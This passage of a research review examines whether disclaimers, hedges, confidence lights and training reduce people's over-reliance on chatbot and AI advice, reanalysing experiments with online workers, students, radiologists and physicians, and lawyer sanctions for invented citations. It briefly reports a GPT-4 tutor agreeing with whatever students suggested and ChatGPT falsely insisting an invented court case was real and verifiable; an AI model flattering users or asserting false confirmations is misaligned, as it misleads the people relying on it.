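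One weak point in this account is that the warning had nearly no effect while the AI was on in Vicente and Matute's third experiment, even though the errors were visible, the task was easy and the warning was clear. Their second experiment had found a drop of about 12 points with the same warning. Some of the disagreement between studies may therefore be chance, since a warning with a true effect of 9 points would quite often produce results like both of these in groups of 80 to 100 people.

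The other weak point is the middle of the Paderborn session, when the AI's accuracy was falling and averaged 60%. With so much wrong advice to catch, scepticism would have improved people's accuracy if it had reduced their acceptance of wrong advice by just over one and a half times as much as their acceptance of right advice. Yet the sceptical group did only marginally better in that phase, with a d′ (in Peters and Scharlau's sense) of 1.4 against 1.3, well within the margin of error. Both groups still did better with this poor advice than people had done alone in the first session, when the average d′ was 0.95, so relying on their own judgment would probably have made them less accurate. They needed to get better at choosing which answers to reject, and the sceptical instructions did not measurably help them do that.

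## Experiments with disclaimers on chatbot answers

Peters and Scharlau gave their sceptical instructions once, before the task began. A disclaimer appears beside the answer, so users can read it while deciding whether to believe the chatbot.

Experiments on disclaimers usually compare people who see a notice with people who see none, so they can also measure the effect of the warning itself. The older research could not do this because Skitka and the researchers in Berlin warned everyone, so their experiments show only what instruction or experience adds to a warning. The main weakness of the disclaimer experiments is that they mostly use chatbots that are wrong at least half the time, which is when suspicion helps most.

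### What one line does to right and wrong answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared a disclaimer with two more elaborate remedies. They gave 400 online workers in the United States four problems. Two were hard logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with five options each. The other two asked how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a photographed jar. Participants answered alone, read advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again, with a small bonus for correct answers. The researchers had prepared good and bad advice for every problem and randomly chose which to show, so about half of the advice was wrong.

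One group saw the plain advice. A second saw the same advice with a last line that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem" and explained that the chatbot might not have the user's full context. For a third group, the researchers coloured the words to which the model had assigned a low probability (uncertainty highlighting). The fourth group read an argument for an answer that was never stated, so people had to work out which option it supported or do the last step of the calculation themselves.

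The table covers only cases where the advice contradicted a person's first answer. For the jars, advice counts as good if it would have improved the first guess, and as followed if the person moved more than halfway toward it.

| | LSAT: right advice followed | LSAT: wrong advice followed | Jars: good advice followed | Jars: bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
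| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% |
| Answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |

On the LSAT questions, all three remedies reduced how often people followed wrong advice, but only the disclaimer did so without also reducing how often they followed right advice. The published rates give a signal detection sensitivity (d′) of 0.26 with plain advice and 0.70 with the disclaimer, with little change in response bias (c). Highlighting and implied answers raised d′ less, to 0.36 and 0.53, and moved c from −0.28 to about 0.1, so they mainly made people less willing to take any advice.

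Highlighting reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 18 points and of right advice by 14 points, a ratio of 1.3 to 1. For implied answers the ratio was 2.4 to 1. By the earlier arithmetic for two options, highlighting lowers users' overall accuracy once the chatbot is right more than about 56% of the time, and implied answers do so above about 70%. With five options the limits are lower still, because someone who rejects wrong advice may choose another wrong answer. Both remedies therefore look useful with a chatbot that is wrong half the time and harmful with an accurate one.

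The disclaimer had a less impressive effect on the jars. The share of good advice that people followed fell by 6 percentage points and the share of bad advice by 8, but either drop could be due to chance. People did give the advice reliably less weight overall, and reliably fewer adopted bad advice outright (21%, against 32% with plain advice). Outright adoption of good advice also seemed to fall, from 47% to 39%.

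Bo, Wan and Anderson point out that the advice on the jars was longer and more detailed. Another likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to test an argument about it, so a reader who takes "verify" seriously can go back to the passage and see whether the chatbot's reasoning follows. Participants couldn't verify a jellybean count, because most of the jellybeans were hidden behind others and the researchers had asked people not to use outside help. The tissue samples and the AI-generated faces in the experiments on scepticism differed in much the same way.

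The LSAT result is also weaker than it looks. The researchers judged each remedy by how often people followed right advice divided by how often they followed wrong advice. The disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62, with a p-value of 0.04. But no p-value in their results is above 0.5, even where two groups have identical rates, which is the pattern that one-sided tests produce. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, and this was one of many comparisons across three remedies and two tasks. The disclaimer also did not detectably raise the share of LSAT questions that people got right. Across all groups, people got 36% right before the advice and 46% after it. They would have got 62% if they had always chosen the right answer when either they or the chatbot had it.

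A line telling people to verify the chatbot's answers may have helped them tell good arguments from bad ones on two LSAT questions, and it added almost no time. The other two remedies took people longer. One of them, implied answers, nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice for the jars, relative to their time on the question.

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that a notice can help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In the study, 419 people in the United States saw 18 questions on general topics, with answers by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, in a ChatGPT-style window. Six answers were right, six contained a minor hallucination (a plausible invention by the model) and six contained a major one. For a question whose correct answer was white, the minor version gave "pale violet hue", and the major version gave neon green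 and described the fact as a secret of the world's space agencies. Half of the participants saw this line, modelled on ChatGPT's own notice at the time, with every answer: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts."

Participants rated each answer from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). The intervals below were calculated from the averages and test statistics in the paper.

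| Answer | Average rating without notice | Average rating with notice | Change | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 3.98 | 4.00 | +0.02 | −0.08 to +0.12 |
| Minor hallucination | 3.29 | 3.13 | −0.16 | −0.30 to −0.02 |
| Major hallucination | 2.56 | 2.30 | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The notice lowered people's ratings of false answers without changing their ratings of true ones, as a good warning should. The effect was small, though. People marked 32% of minor hallucinations as inaccurate with the notice, compared with 25% without it, and 57% of major ones, compared with 48%. A person who saw the notice caught about one more of the 12 false answers than a person who didn't.

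Participants probably did this well because the questions covered everyday subjects they already knew something about. Nahar and colleagues similarly say that motivation can't improve detection in people who lack the knowledge or ability.

The participants' whole job was to judge accuracy, which would make a notice about accuracy more relevant to them than to someone planning a trip, so the notice may have had more effect than it would in ordinary use. But the researchers say they informed participants that the texts were machine-generated and could contain hallucinations. If that included the people without the notice, the experiment measured what a notice on every answer adds to a warning at the start, and the full effect of warning people could be larger.

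### Doubt that does not reach the decision

Nahar and colleagues also gave participants buttons to like, dislike or share each answer. People who saw the notice disliked more of the answers (31%, against 27% without it), but they liked and shared false answers about as often as people who didn't see it. Participants pressed the buttons before rating the answer's accuracy, so they may not yet have thought much about whether it was accurate, just as most people don't when they read a chatbot's answers.

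*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested whether lowering people's trust in AI-generated information in advance would protect them from a misleading AI-written news article. Psychologists call this inoculation, and it is a much stronger message than one line under a chat window. The preprint describes two experiments with 1,223 people, in which the article influenced their reasoning. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the inoculation lowered trust in AI as a source but did not reduce the article's influence.

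Debunking the article afterwards did reduce its influence, according to a Royal Society media release on the study. Debunking deals with the article's content, whereas the inoculation dealt only with where such articles come from. A reader who has learned that AI-written text can mislead still has to work out whether a particular text does. But writing a debunking requires knowing which claims are false, and a company that knew this about its chatbot's answer would presumably not have shown the answer.

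*Disclosures & Disclaimers*, by Bo, Kumar and colleagues, reports the only experiment in an ordinary setting. Students in an advanced database course at a Canadian university were given a tutor built on GPT-4 for an assignment that carried bonus marks. Of the 199 students who completed the assignment, 188 talked to the tutor. Before using it, students read either its full instructions, a summary of its goals, or an unrelated text. For about half of the students, the researchers also instructed the tutor to end each response with a caution, such as "Remember to double-check your analysis for accuracy."

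Students first answered alone a hard question with several correct options, then revised their answer with the tutor's help. Although the researchers had planted no errors, the tutor gave poor help on this question, partly because it tended to agree with whatever a student suggested. Consulting it lowered students' marks by an average of 0.10 out of 1, but their confidence in their answers rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale.

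Students who saw the cautions lost 0.05 marks on average, and students who didn't lost 0.14. The difference has a p-value of 0.06, and a simple 95% interval runs from about zero to 0.18 marks. The result favours the cautions but is too weak to support the claim in Bo, Kumar and colleagues' discussion that disclaimers improved performance. They also take it as a sign that students relied less on bad advice, but students who saw the cautions did not make reliably fewer changes to their answers (1.04 on average, against 1.26).

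Because the tutor mostly misled students on this question, the experiment can't show whether the cautions would also have discouraged them from accepting good help. The researchers added the caution by changing the tutor's instructions, which may have changed its answers too. Some of the gap between the groups could therefore come from differences in those answers rather than from the caution.

Students who saw the cautions wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words against 22, a reliable difference. The researchers suggest that these students were adding more of their own reasoning. But no student mentioned the cautions in the comments at the end. Many asked for a tutor whose accuracy somebody else had guaranteed, and one wanted a promise that any mistake copied from the tutor into an exam would count against the tutor and not the student. Skitka's participants who liked to off-load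 responsibility onto the monitoring aid followed the largest number of wrong directives, and a notice to check gives such people a duty they are trying to hand over.

### Hedges on particular answers

A chatbot can also express doubt about particular answers instead of showing the same notice on all of them. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond when it does. The study asked 404 online workers eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people can't answer from memory, and let them use any source they liked. One group had no AI. The others saw answers that the researchers had collected in July 2023 from Copilot in Bing, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, and presented as coming from a fictional system. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

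In two of the groups, half of the answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and the other saw impersonal ones ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

| Group | Final answers that were correct |
|---|---|
| No AI | 74% |
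| AI answers, no hedges | 64% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal hedges | 68% |
| AI answers, half with first-person hedges | 73% |

Only the first-person hedges made a reliable difference. With them, people did about as well as they would have without AI, which is as much as anyone could expect when the AI was no more accurate than a coin toss.

In the group without AI, 93% of final answers rested partly on the person's own internet search, compared with 19% among people who saw unhedged AI answers and 27% among those who saw answers with first-person hedges. The difference between the last two figures could be chance. So seeing an AI answer removed most of the searching, and the hedges restored little of it. The AI answers came with links, but people clicked on one in only about a third of cases, although they claimed to have read the linked sources in about two-thirds. One participant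 said a link's title was enough if it agreed with the AI.

Within the two hedged groups, Kim and colleagues compared answers with and without a hedge. They describe this part of the analysis as exploratory.

| Type of hedge | Right answers accepted: no hedge | Right answers accepted: hedge | Wrong answers accepted: no hedge | Wrong answers accepted: hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 92% | 89% | 56% | 48% |
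| Impersonal | 95% | 83% | 67% | 52% |

Although the hedges gave no information about whether an answer was right, people rejected hedged answers more often when they were wrong than when they were right. The best explanation is that the hedges led people to check. People in the first-person group reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others, and a search tends to show whether an answer is right. The LSAT disclaimer may have worked the same way, by leading people to check answers against the passage.

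The first-person hedge reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 8.4 points for every 3 points it reduced acceptance of right ones. On yes-or-no questions, this improves users' accuracy overall as long as the hedged answers are right less than about 74% of the time. For the impersonal hedge, the limit is about 57%. These limits are based on small differences and could be well off, but they illustrate why hedging individual answers can work better than a blanket notice: a hedge can be added only to answers that are unlikely enough to be right.

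Suppose a chatbot gets 95 of 100 such questions right, and 4 of its 5 errors fall among 10 answers that it can identify as shaky. Putting the first-person hedge on only those 10 answers prevents about 0.34 errors and causes about 0.18, a tiny net gain. Putting it on all 100 prevents about 0.4 errors but causes almost 3, so it does more harm than good.

This depends on the chatbot having some indication of which answers are unreliable. Kim and colleagues cite research which found that language models produce phrases like "I'm not sure, but" and "Obviously" unprompted, but that these phrases are a poor guide to whether the answer is right, and that models tend to be overconfident. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Blanchard and colleagues, found a consistent gap between models' knowledge and users' estimates of it. When they matched the confidence expressed in the text to the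 model's internal confidence, users got better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

Highlighting individual words is a more precise form of the same idea, with mixed results. Spatharioti and colleagues (2025) had people choose cars using either a traditional search engine or a search tool based on a language model, which sometimes gave wrong information about a car. People found the language model tool more satisfying even when their choices were less accurate. Highlighting the doubtful parts of its answers reduced over-reliance in this experiment, but on the LSAT questions, highlighting reduced reliance on both correct and incorrect answers.

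The measure behind the colours may explain some of this. Bo, Wan and Anderson highlighted words according to the probability the model gave them as it wrote. A word can have a low probability because the model has no good basis for the claim, or because several wordings would have worked. A reader who sees a harmless adjective in red may then distrust a sound argument. Participants knew that red meant "uncertain" but not which kind of uncertainty, and they rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than plain advice.

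Making an answer easier to check seems to help more reliably than marking it as doubtful. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment, led by the same researcher as the one on hedges, in which links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. Adding only an explanation increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, and people asked fewer follow-up questions. An explanation can make an answer feel complete without giving readers anything to check it against.

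### How strong the case against general notices is

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the "weakest and most mixed effects" of the remedies they reviewed. The effects are mixed, but "weakest" is harder to defend because only three of the 18 studies in their table tested a general notice: the LSAT and jar experiment, the misinformation experiment by Spearing and colleagues, and a trial with medical students in which "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no difference.

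The review does not compare effect sizes, and it omits the experiment on hallucinations of different sizes and the one with the database tutor, whose results both tend to favour notices. The LSAT and jar experiment compared a general notice with two other remedies, and the notice did best on one of the two tasks. Blanchard and colleagues take that study as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour, but its results fit that interpretation badly. On the LSAT questions, the disclaimer changed which advice people followed but didn't reliably change how accurate they thought the advice was.

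Their wider criticisms of the research are more convincing. They found no study that varied the subject of the answers, so nobody knows whether people check a chatbot's medical advice more closely than its hotel recommendations. There are few field studies of the chatbots that companies and public bodies offer.

There is only thin evidence for the more serious charge that disclaimers might backfire by making a chatbot look honest, so that people trust it more. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), 52 people gave 378 ratings after reading short advisory texts with a disclaimer in various positions or with none. The position made no reliable difference, and the evidence of a backfire comes from a few written comments, such as one that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations. The ratings are weak evidence either way, because people who had seen no disclaimer still rated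 its influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, barely below the 3.23 to 3.40 of those who had.

Kim and colleagues asked 186 people why the system sometimes expressed uncertainty, and 102 said it had trouble with that particular question. Only a handful thought the hedges were there to make the system look human, protect its credibility or avoid liability. A notice would backfire if it made people accept more wrong answers, and none of the experiments described here found that.

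### Fewer errors to catch

All of these experiments used models that newer ones have replaced.

| Experiment | Source of the answers | Wrong answers | Where the errors came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Copilot in Bing, July 2023 | 4 of 8 | The system's own mistakes, on questions that the researchers selected |
| Nahar and colleagues | GPT-3.5, September 2023 | 12 of 18 | Inventions that the researchers prompted |
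| Bo, Kumar and colleagues | GPT-4, spring 2024 | Not fixed in advance | The tutor's own mistakes |
| Bo, Wan and Anderson | GPT-4o, 2024 | About half | Bad advice that the researchers prepared |

Chatbots have since become more accurate, so ordinary users meet errors far less often than these participants did. A notice would therefore help them catch fewer errors, even if it works as well as before. In the hallucination experiment, the notice raised the chance of catching a false answer by about 8 percentage points, or one extra catch for about every 13 false answers. Two-thirds of the answers were false, so each extra catch took about 20 answers. If one answer in 50 were false, it would take about 650.

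Possible harm to right answers also matters more when 98% of the answers are right. The notice had no detectable effect on ratings of right answers, but the experiment could have missed a drop of up to 0.08 on the five-point scale, which could outweigh the benefit at that accuracy. Ruling that out would take many more participants than any of these experiments had, or far more right answers for each person to judge.

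The errors current chatbots still make are probably also harder to spot. Few of these chatbots would generate the claim that space agencies are hiding a neon green object, but a wrong date or dosage looks no different from the rest of an otherwise sound answer. People caught fewer minor hallucinations than major ones, and the notice helped less with the minor ones (about 6 points, compared with 9).

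A more accurate chatbot doesn't automatically make its users more accurate, and a disclaimer about errors addresses only part of the problem. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Bean and colleagues (2026) in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios, some of them with one of three language models. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used their usual sources. The loss must therefore occur in the conversation, in what people ask or what they take from the reply. A warning that the model makes mistakes might even lead them to discard correct information.

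Nobody has tested whether a disclaimer keeps its effect over weeks of ordinary use. Participants in the online experiments saw between 4 and 18 answers in one sitting of about 10 to 20 minutes, and the students saw the cautions during one assignment. Bo, Wan and Anderson expect people to learn to ignore a fixed disclaimer, as hospital staff learn to ignore alarms that are usually false. They think disclaimers may work best for new users and for tools used only occasionally. They also suggest showing the disclaimer only where errors are especially likely, which would make it much more like a hedge on a particular answer.

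## Doctors and lawyers who had been trained or warned

Most people in the disclaimer experiments knew little about the questions and lost nothing by answering wrongly. Doctors and lawyers know their subjects, have a duty to check what they sign, and can harm a patient or client if they don't. If telling people about errors works best on those who are able and motivated to check, it should work better on doctors and lawyers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with accountability, the task, and the interface.

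### Expertise in the subject

The clearest evidence that expertise protects people comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first 10 suggestions were right, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

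| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced readers here were less likely to accept wrong suggestions, which is the effect a warning is meant to have. The most experienced did as well as the others when the suggestion was right, and more than twice as well as the least experienced when it was wrong. But wrong suggestions still lowered their scores by 37 points, so a warning would have had plenty of room to help.

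*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents at two levels of training, found an even stronger protective effect of seniority (odds ratio 0.09). The sample was very small, and the residents read written cases instead of images.

Automation bias was milder among pathologists. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their estimates overall, but they also gave up correct first estimates for wrong ones from the AI at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Experts with more professional experience relied on the AI less, which isn't necessarily an advantage, since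 the AI helped on average.

Experience with images presumably helps because it makes the AI's advice easier to check. A radiologist who has read thousands of mammograms can compare the AI's reading with her own. Knowing that AI makes mistakes is a different kind of knowledge, and the experiments that gave it to doctors and medical students found less benefit.

### A notice for medical students

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year medical students three short written cases with two possible diagnoses each. After choosing a diagnosis, students read an argument for the other one, attributed to ChatGPT, and could then switch. A randomly chosen group also saw a prominent notice that read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students switched in 15.9% of cases with the notice and 15.3% without it.

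Kıyak and colleagues think the students already found ChatGPT so unconvincing that a warning could hardly lower its credibility further. They note that the students' average weight of advice was 0.15, well below the 0.30 average in earlier research on advice. But weight of advice is a measure for numerical estimates. With two diagnoses, a student can only stay (0) or switch (1), so the average weight is just the share of switches. A student who moved 30% of the way toward ChatGPT's diagnosis would still have picked the original one and scored zero. Rosbach and colleagues mention a study in which general practitioners gave an AI's cancer risk estimates a weight of about 0.54, so medical people don't always think so little of AI advice.

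The cases themselves are a bigger difficulty. The researchers wrote each one to fit both diagnoses, and ChatGPT always disagreed with the student. Students couldn't usefully follow the advice to "Check important info", since a second look at the case would have supported either answer. Neither switching nor refusing to switch was a mistake, so the experiment can test whether the notice made students more stubborn, but not whether a notice helps them catch errors.

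Even on stubbornness, the data don't fully support the title. The 95% interval for the change, calculated from the two rates, runs from about 5 points fewer switches to 7 points more, and it should be somewhat wider because each student decided three times. The study could therefore have missed a one-third reduction in switches. Among students who kept their first diagnosis, 60% of those with the notice explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, against 51% of those without it (p = 0.059). That difference may be chance, or the notice may have made some students think a little harder before reaching the same decision.

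The students who saw no notice had very likely also seen the same sentence before, in ChatGPT itself. If so, the experiment tested the effect of one more reminder on people who had already been warned.

### Videos for radiologists

A warning from respected colleagues might carry more weight than a brief written disclaimer. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) tested something similar with 92 radiologists, most from Iran and the rest from Europe. Some were randomly assigned to watch a video in which authorities on medical AI spoke before they started. One video covered the potential of AI in medical diagnosis, another its pitfalls and limitations, and a third both. A control group watched no video, and three other groups took part in a separate test of explanations.

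Each radiologist graded 15 pairs of mammograms on a standard five-point scale, with a separate grade for each breast. They could see an AI suggestion with one click, and did so 84% of the time. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and made 8 of the 30 wrong, but the radiologists believed a real AI had produced them.

Radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. The paper's percentages imply that they accepted a little over 60% of the wrong suggestions. The radiologists who had watched the different videos did not differ significantly from those who had watched none.

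This is weaker evidence against warnings than it seems, because the study was small. Its 92 radiologists were split between seven groups, so about 13 people saw each video, and each person saw only eight wrong suggestions. The video on pitfalls would therefore have had to raise accuracy on wrong suggestions by about 17 points, from 28% to 45%, for the study to detect the effect reliably.

The other feature is how the researchers averaged errors. When they compared radiologists with more and less experience of AI, the mean errors were 0.05 and 0.06 points on the scale, although more than a third of the grades were wrong. Averages can be that close to zero only if grades that were too high cancelled out grades that were too low. The planted errors were balanced too, with four suggestions too high and four too low. A radiologist who learned to ignore all eight would make far fewer mistakes,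 but her average error might not change. If the researchers compared the video groups in the same way, they could have missed a benefit from the warning. The same problem affects their finding that experience made no difference, which is otherwise hard to reconcile with Dratsch's results.

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues suggest that the radiologists' general attitude toward AI mattered little compared with the images, the AI's suggestions and the coloured maps showing where it had supposedly found something.

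The time radiologists spent on a case didn't distinguish correct disagreements with the AI from incorrect ones. They averaged 79 seconds across all cases, 89 when they overruled a wrong suggestion and found the right grade, and 95 when they overruled a right suggestion and graded too high. When they disagreed with the AI, they were wrong 70% of the time. Overall, they got 64% of the grades right, and copying every suggestion would have got them 73%, so a video that only made them disagree more often would probably have lowered their accuracy.

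### Physicians who had taken a course on AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate AI output critically. They then diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

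| | Sound recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases without errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the second group got the right first-choice diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some of those correct diagnoses probably came from physicians who never read the bad advice.

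Planted errors still lowered the physicians' scores by 14 points after 20 hours of training. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show how much the training reduced that loss. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30. It is also unclear how much of the course dealt with automation bias.

Physicians don't always need to be more suspicious of a model, as an earlier trial shows. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 trained physicians diagnosed cases with or without a language model, and no errors were planted in its answers. Those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians using it. Poor prompts may explain some of that gap, but some of it probably comes from physicians rejecting or ignoring good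 answers.

The two losses look similar in size, but half of the recommendations in the later trial were wrong. If only one in 20 were wrong, and each wrong one caused a 28-point loss, the average loss would be 1.4 points, which a general increase in wariness could easily outweigh.

Formal training in research methods also doesn't necessarily lead doctors to check AI output more. *The Verification Gap*, a survey of medical trainees and professionals in Pakistan, found widespread AI use and weak verification habits. Respondents with this training disclosed their AI use more consistently, but the training was not linked to more verification. The survey relied on self-reports and didn't adjust for other differences between the groups.

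### An accuracy figure and a traffic light

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which the Lahore team randomised which physicians saw a message about errors, rather than which ones saw errors. Seventy-two physicians, all with AI training, diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured light.

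According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models from different companies each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the light's color. Red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant it was higher but below 100%, and green meant all three ratings were 100%.

Physicians given the two cues scored 7.6 points higher than those without them (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the two Lahore trials are roughly comparable, this gain is about half the drop in physicians' scores that planted errors caused the year before.

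Of these trials, this one comes closest to testing error-rate disclosure on professionals, but no group saw only the accuracy figure, so its separate effect is unknown. The figure probably contributed very little, as with the overall accuracy figures in earlier experiments. It also described performance on test sets, whereas half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong. Physicians could use the light, like a confidence score, to see where to look.

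The light may also have worked better in the trial than it would in a hospital. The researchers inserted the errors into the recommendations, and another model may spot an inserted mistake quite easily. When a model makes its own mistake, other models trained on similar text may make the same mistake and rate it highly. A trial that used the chatbot's own errors and compared four groups (no cue, the figure, the light, and both) would settle both questions.

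### Invented citations in court

The doctors in these trials diagnosed fictional patients, but court cases provide evidence from work with real stakes. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers for filing AI-generated documents that cited invented cases or other false authorities. The courts held that the lawyers had failed in their professional duty to check the documents, and did not accept the tool's error as an excuse.

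Lawyers ought to be the easiest professionals to protect from this kind of mistake, because anyone with access to a legal database can find out whether a case exists. Suppose that looking up a citation costs $5 of a lawyer's time and catches 95% of invented citations, and that filing an invented one costs $5,000 on average. Checking then saves money if more than about one citation in 1,000 is invented. The lawyers were also under a standing order to check, as Skitka's verification crews were.

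One reason some of them didn't check may be that a citation makes a claim look as if it has already been checked. Readers wonder where a bare claim comes from, but a case name with a volume and page number looks like a source. The participant in the medical search experiment who was satisfied with a link's title did something similar.

These cases can't show that warnings don't work on lawyers, because they leave out the lawyers who checked. Anyone who uses a chatbot has probably seen a notice that it makes mistakes, but the number of cases doesn't reveal how many lawyers checked its citations. Suppose that chatbots put invented citations into 1,000 draft filings, lawyers catch 900 of them, and courts notice half of the rest. That produces 50 cases. There would also be 50 cases if chatbots put invented citations into only 100 drafts, no lawyer checked anything, and courts noticed half.

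Knowing that the sanctioned lawyers had seen a warning wouldn't help much either in judging whether warnings work. If 95% of lawyers who use chatbots have seen one, and it has no effect, about 95 of every 100 sanctioned lawyers will have seen it. If it halves the chance of filing an invented citation, about 90 will have. It would take several hundred cases to tell the two apart.

A rising number of cases is just as ambiguous. If lawyers used chatbots three times as much but skipped checking half as often, the number of cases would still rise by half. Courts may also have become better at noticing these failures.

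Estimating a rate would require checking filings that nobody has complained about. A court could draw a random sample, look up every citation, and ask the lawyers whether they had used a chatbot. A law firm could also test a notice by showing it in its research tool to a random half of its lawyers and logging how many in each half open the cases the tool cites before they file.

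## Error notices in products and in law

Much of what chatbot users hear about a chatbot's errors comes from the company that runs it. In 2023, OpenAI warned in a footer under the ChatGPT window that the program "may produce inaccurate information". The software developer Simon Willison called this "a massive understatement" after reading a transcript in which ChatGPT falsely stated that an invented court case was real and that legal databases, which the program couldn't open, would confirm it. He argued that one sentence in a footer wasn't enough, even for people who had read it.

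The line that Kıyak and colleagues later showed to medical students, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info," adds an instruction to the warning. Users must still decide what is important, which depends partly on the error rate. If a check costs $3 and catches 80% of errors, as in the earlier example, it is worthwhile at a 10% error rate when a mistake would cost more than about $38, and at a 1% error rate when a mistake would cost more than $375.

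OpenAI gives more detail on separate pages. *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, a help page, lists errors such as wrong dates and invented quotations, and encourages users to verify important information from reliable sources. *Responsible and safe use* warns more briefly that the models may sometimes produce incorrect information. *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* gives the most specific advice. It explains that errors are more likely if a question is ambiguous, if the details are very complex or specific, or if the answer depends on recent information, and it advises readers to open any links and check that they support the answer. Its explanation of when errors are likely comes closest to the descriptions of error patterns that helped people in experiments, but users who never look for the guide won't see it.

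None of these warnings includes an error rate. The New Kerala news article *Use ChatGPT as second opinion, not primary source* put GPT-5's share of incorrect responses at about 10%, but users can't do much with that number unless they know which questions it is based on.

### Disclaimers inside the answers

Willison noted that OpenAI was also training ChatGPT to include warnings in its replies. Such a warning stays with the text when a user copies it into an email. It can also reach people who use another company's chatbot built on the same model, where OpenAI's footer doesn't appear.

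Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, counted warnings of this kind in medical answers. They collected 500 questions about symptoms, emergencies, medicines, mental health and test results, based on what people search for online. In early 2025 they asked 17 language models each question three times. They counted a reply as having a disclaimer only if it stated that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. Advice to see a doctor did not count.

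| Year of the models | Number of models | Average share of answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

These averages make the decline look smoother than it was. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash attached disclaimers to 57.2% of its answers. If 7.5% is a simple average over nine models, the other eight averaged only about 1.3%, so most models had almost stopped including disclaimers by then. The fall is clearest among OpenAI's models, from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5.

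The team also gave 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and skin photographs to models that accept images. They report that disclaimers fell from 19.6% of answers in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the second figure doesn't match their breakdown by model. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of four models from 2025, attached disclaimers to 26.9% of its answers about mammograms, 68.8% about X-rays and 26.0% about skin. The other three were at or near zero, so the average should be about 10%. The same calculation for 2023 gives 20%, close to the published figure. By this calculation, the share of answers with disclaimers roughly halved, and nearly all the disclaimers in 2025 came from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

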